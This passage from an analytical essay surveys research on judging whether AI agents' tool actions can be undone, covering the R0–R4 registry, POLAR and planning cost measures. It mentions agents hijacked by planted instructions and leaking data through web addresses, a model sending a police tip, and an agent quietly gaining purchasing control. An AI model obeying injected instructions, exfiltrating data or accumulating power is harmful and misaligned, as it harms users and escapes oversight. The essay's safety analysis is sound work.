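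The definition of a compensable action depends on a preference, since the result has to be acceptable under the user's instructions. It does not have to be acceptable to the person who received the mistaken email. A correction also may not restore that person's trust, as the experiment with broken promises suggests.

Zhai and colleagues focus mainly on users who change their minds while an agent is working. They argue that better planning cannot remove the cost of compensating for what the agent has already done, which follows directly from their definitions. They also define a reversibility ratio ρ, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer that a run of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. That is true only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. If five of an agent's ten tools are irreversible, ρ is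 0.5 and the formula gives an average of at least ten such actions in twenty steps, but an agent that spends those steps reading files has done nothing that needs to be undone.

The experiments used simulated tasks such as planning an event. Partway through, the user changed the instructions so that they contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. The proposed method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it and plans again from there. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method scored 3.07 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.17 for starting over, 1.99 for ignoring the change and 3.79 for an agent given the final instructions from the outset. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

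Knowing each tool's class therefore saves a lot of work. But the researchers labelled every simulated tool in advance, so the experiments don't test whether anyone can label real tools correctly.

### Five classes for real tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to label real tools by whether their actions can be undone. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

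| Class | When it applies | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | the action changes nothing outside the agent | act | 333 |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | 39 |
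| R4 | nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | never act without explicit permission | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. Tools missing from the registry are also placed in R4, unless a trusted source has described them.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if somebody recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message therefore doesn't undo it, since its readers may remember what it said. For the same reason, deliberately sending content to outsiders counts as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

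The police tip would have been rated R4 on the day the model sent it, although apparently nobody read it for 81 days. It would have failed the R1 test in any case, because the model presumably had no authority to delete tips from a police website.

Each tool has a recovery declaration, which gives the tool's class and the reason for it. The declaration can also contain rules that depend on the details of a request, so that previewing a change to a file is R0 but making the change is not. It can record how long an undo remains possible, but not how long anyone would take to notice the mistake, which was the problem in Philadelphia. An organisation that deploys an agent can lower a tool's class if it gives a reason, for example that it saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

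Tool authors can already attach hints to MCP tools, stating whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with the registry, and the classes differed for 118. The hints can't express compensation, so none of them converted to R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry's classes, and 41 only under the classes based on hints.

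The registry isn't a reliable standard either. Sufi re-rated 148 of its tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and gave the same class as the registry for only 75. Sufi agreed with the registry on just one of the 31 tools it lists as exactly restorable. Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 were stricter than the registry's, partly because they rested on different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who would have to repair it. The disagreement is striking because the tools are well documented and have fairly simple functions, and Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, was applying its definitions.

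### What happened when they tried to undo things

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some of the declarations by carrying out actions and trying to reverse them. In one test, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept that work. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

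In a database test, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the agent deleted the table. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the row was gone.

An impact measure that uses the starting state as its baseline would score both cases as perfect restorations. A measure that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing would detect the colleague's missing paragraph, because the colleague would presumably have written it anyway. It would probably not detect the missing row, because without the agent there would have been no table to put it in.

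Other tests found smaller exceptions. The documented way to undo a saved version in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Deleting one kind of database table left an empty bookkeeping table behind. Whether such residue matters depends on what one includes in the state. This choice is again a coarse-graining, here made by a software engineer, and Waghmare and Sufi had to specify it for each test. For Git, they compared the files and the merge record but ignored logs and timestamps.

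The name of an action can also be a poor guide to whether it is reversible. After a browser tab with unsaved text was closed, the text could be recovered from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Scores for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with scores. For each tool in a given business, a human curator writes down what would reverse its effects and what would be lost in the process. Before an agent changes anything, a program searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. Each step receives a score:

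- w for an exact inverse, where w is the curator's confidence in the entry
- w for a change that is reversible under some condition, if the condition holds, and otherwise 0
- w(1 − ℓ) for compensation, where ℓ is the share the curator considers lost
- 0 if the action uses something up for good or sends anything outside the system

The weakest step determines the score of the whole sequence, and the program refuses any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose w is 0.9 and cancelling a booking incurs a fee. If the curator sets the loss at 0.10, the score is 0.81 and the agent may go ahead. With a loss of 0.12, the score is 0.792 and the program refuses the action.

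Kang and colleagues tested this in simulated customer service for three companies, with six language models and 150 attempted runs for each combination. They compared it with no check and with a critic, another language model that reads the conversation and decides in two steps whether to allow the action. An older version of the critic only answered "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE", but the main results use the two-step procedure, which they adapted from a method for detecting actions that don't match the user's intentions. The table shows how many of the six models had better average task performance with the curator's scores.

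| Company | Better than no check | Better than the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | 6 |
| Retailer | 1 | 1 |
| Telecom provider | 3 | 1 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The airline results are the most favourable, but even there the scores may not be the cause. In one variant, the program accepted only exact inverses, and since the airline's tools have none, it refused nearly every change. For the model tested, this improved performance by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same experiments. The benefit may therefore come from preventing a weak agent from making many changes.

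At the retailer, the program often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because the curator had classed them as effects outside the system. But customers may be entitled to both, and returning goods is the usual way to undo a purchase.

### The price of getting back

Researchers in automated planning, which studies how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, have worked on undoing actions since at least 2008. In the simplest case, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that preceded it. Researchers later studied whether this is possible from every state in which the action is available, and whether a single plan works for all of them. In 2024 Med, Chrpa, Morak and Faber extended the theory to actions with several possible outcomes. Such an action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, some path might lead back to the original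 state. It is strongly reversible if a plan guarantees an eventual return, assuming that every possible outcome of an action eventually occurs if the agent keeps trying it.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add prices. For a given plan of return,

weak cost = the largest, over all outcomes, of the cheapest successful return

strong cost = the largest, over all outcomes, of the most expensive return

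One example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, it either succeeds or finds that the item is unavailable. It can reverse the first outcome by removing the item and the second by searching for it again, so reversing either outcome costs 1.

Placing the order is harder to reverse. If the item has not shipped, the agent can cancel the order, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it first, and the total is 12. The weak cost is therefore 12. The strong cost is unbounded, because the item may be unavailable any number of times when the agent tries to put it back.

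A cost can be unbounded even when its average is small. If each attempt to add the item has a cost of 2 and fails one time in ten, the agent needs 1.11 attempts on average, and the average cost of getting back from a shipped order is about 12.2. Canonaco and colleagues leave out such averages because their planning models contain no probabilities. They suggest that an agent could act on its own if the strong cost is small, and otherwise ask a person.

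When applied to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, the method found a possible way back for 900. Of these, 383 had a bounded strong cost and 506 had a guaranteed return with no bound on its cost. The method proved 158 actions irreversible and was inconclusive for the other 813, or 43% of the total. Assigning costs to actions differently raised the median weak cost from 5 to 17 or 20 but did not change the classification.

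A designer could use joules to measure what it takes to undo an action. For a returned parcel, this would include at least the van's fuel. If the action was sending a tip to the police, the measure would count the tiny amount of energy needed to send a correction but not the value of a detective's time.

### Who makes the judgement

The systems differ in who decides whether an action is reversible, and in whether they count a common action, sending a message to an outsider, as reversible.

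| System | Who judges in advance | What happens during use | A message to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | the tool's author | a program converts hints to classes | R4 if the hint mentions the outside world |
| Classes R0 to R4 | the registry's authors, with AI help; the deploying organisation may adjust | a program applies the rules | R4 |
| Four classes based on sagas | the researchers who labelled the tools | a language model checks for conflicts with new instructions | compensable by a correction |
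| POLAR | a curator | a program searches for a way back | score of 0 |
| Model critic | nobody | a language model decides each time | varies |
| Reversal costs | whoever writes the planning model | a planner calculates the cost | depends on whether the state includes what readers know |

None of these systems uses energy, entropy or any other physical quantity. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a forerunner, and Kang and colleagues cite precedence, but their systems calculate neither. In everyday software, then, the judgement of reversibility comes from people who know what a tool is for, or from a language model trained on human writing.

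This only modestly supports Armstrong's view that reversibility depends on human preferences, because none of these studies tried a physical measure and found that it failed. Developers had an easier option, since every tool already had a name and usually a description. The declarations also include physical facts, such as whether a backup exists and whether the agent has permission to use it. This resembles Myrvold's account of entropy, in which reversibility depends on the means available. Deciding which leftover effects are acceptable and whose knowledge of a message counts does depend on human preferences.

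### Outside software

Reversibility is unusually easy to judge in software, because a program can copy a file perfectly before changing it and there is a finite list of tools to label. Neither is true of a kitchen or a building site. The five classes barely distinguish between physical actions, since all changes to physical things fall into a single category under R3. Moving a chair and demolishing a wall would have the same label unless someone wrote more detailed rules.

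Labels also become less useful as tools become more general. A tool for deleting a calendar entry does one thing, but a tool for clicking on web pages can submit a search or a false tip to the police. Labeling every click as irreversible would be cautious, but people would have to approve so many clicks that they might stop reading the requests.

Even simple tools can be harmful in combination. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A simpler rule, which required approval for every change but not for reading, would have stopped 18 of the 29. Their rules would have stopped all of them, because they also required approval to visit unapproved web addresses once the agent had read data. Opening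 a page can send private information out in the address, even though it looks like reading. When they treated these visits as ordinary reading, their rules no longer did better than the simpler one. In harmless runs, their rules would have required approval about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule.

More capable agents may need less protection from their own mistakes. In the airline simulation, POLAR made the two strongest models perform worse, presumably because it blocked more good actions than bad ones. But performance on a customer's task doesn't measure harm, and an agent that makes few mistakes could still do great damage if it pursued the wrong goal.

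A software agent might gain control of a company's purchasing without taking any action that looks irreversible. It could do so through contracts that the company can cancel for a fee, and each signature would count as compensable. A tool's reversibility label does not show how much control the agent already has. Turner's attainable utility preservation aims to detect this kind of growth in power.
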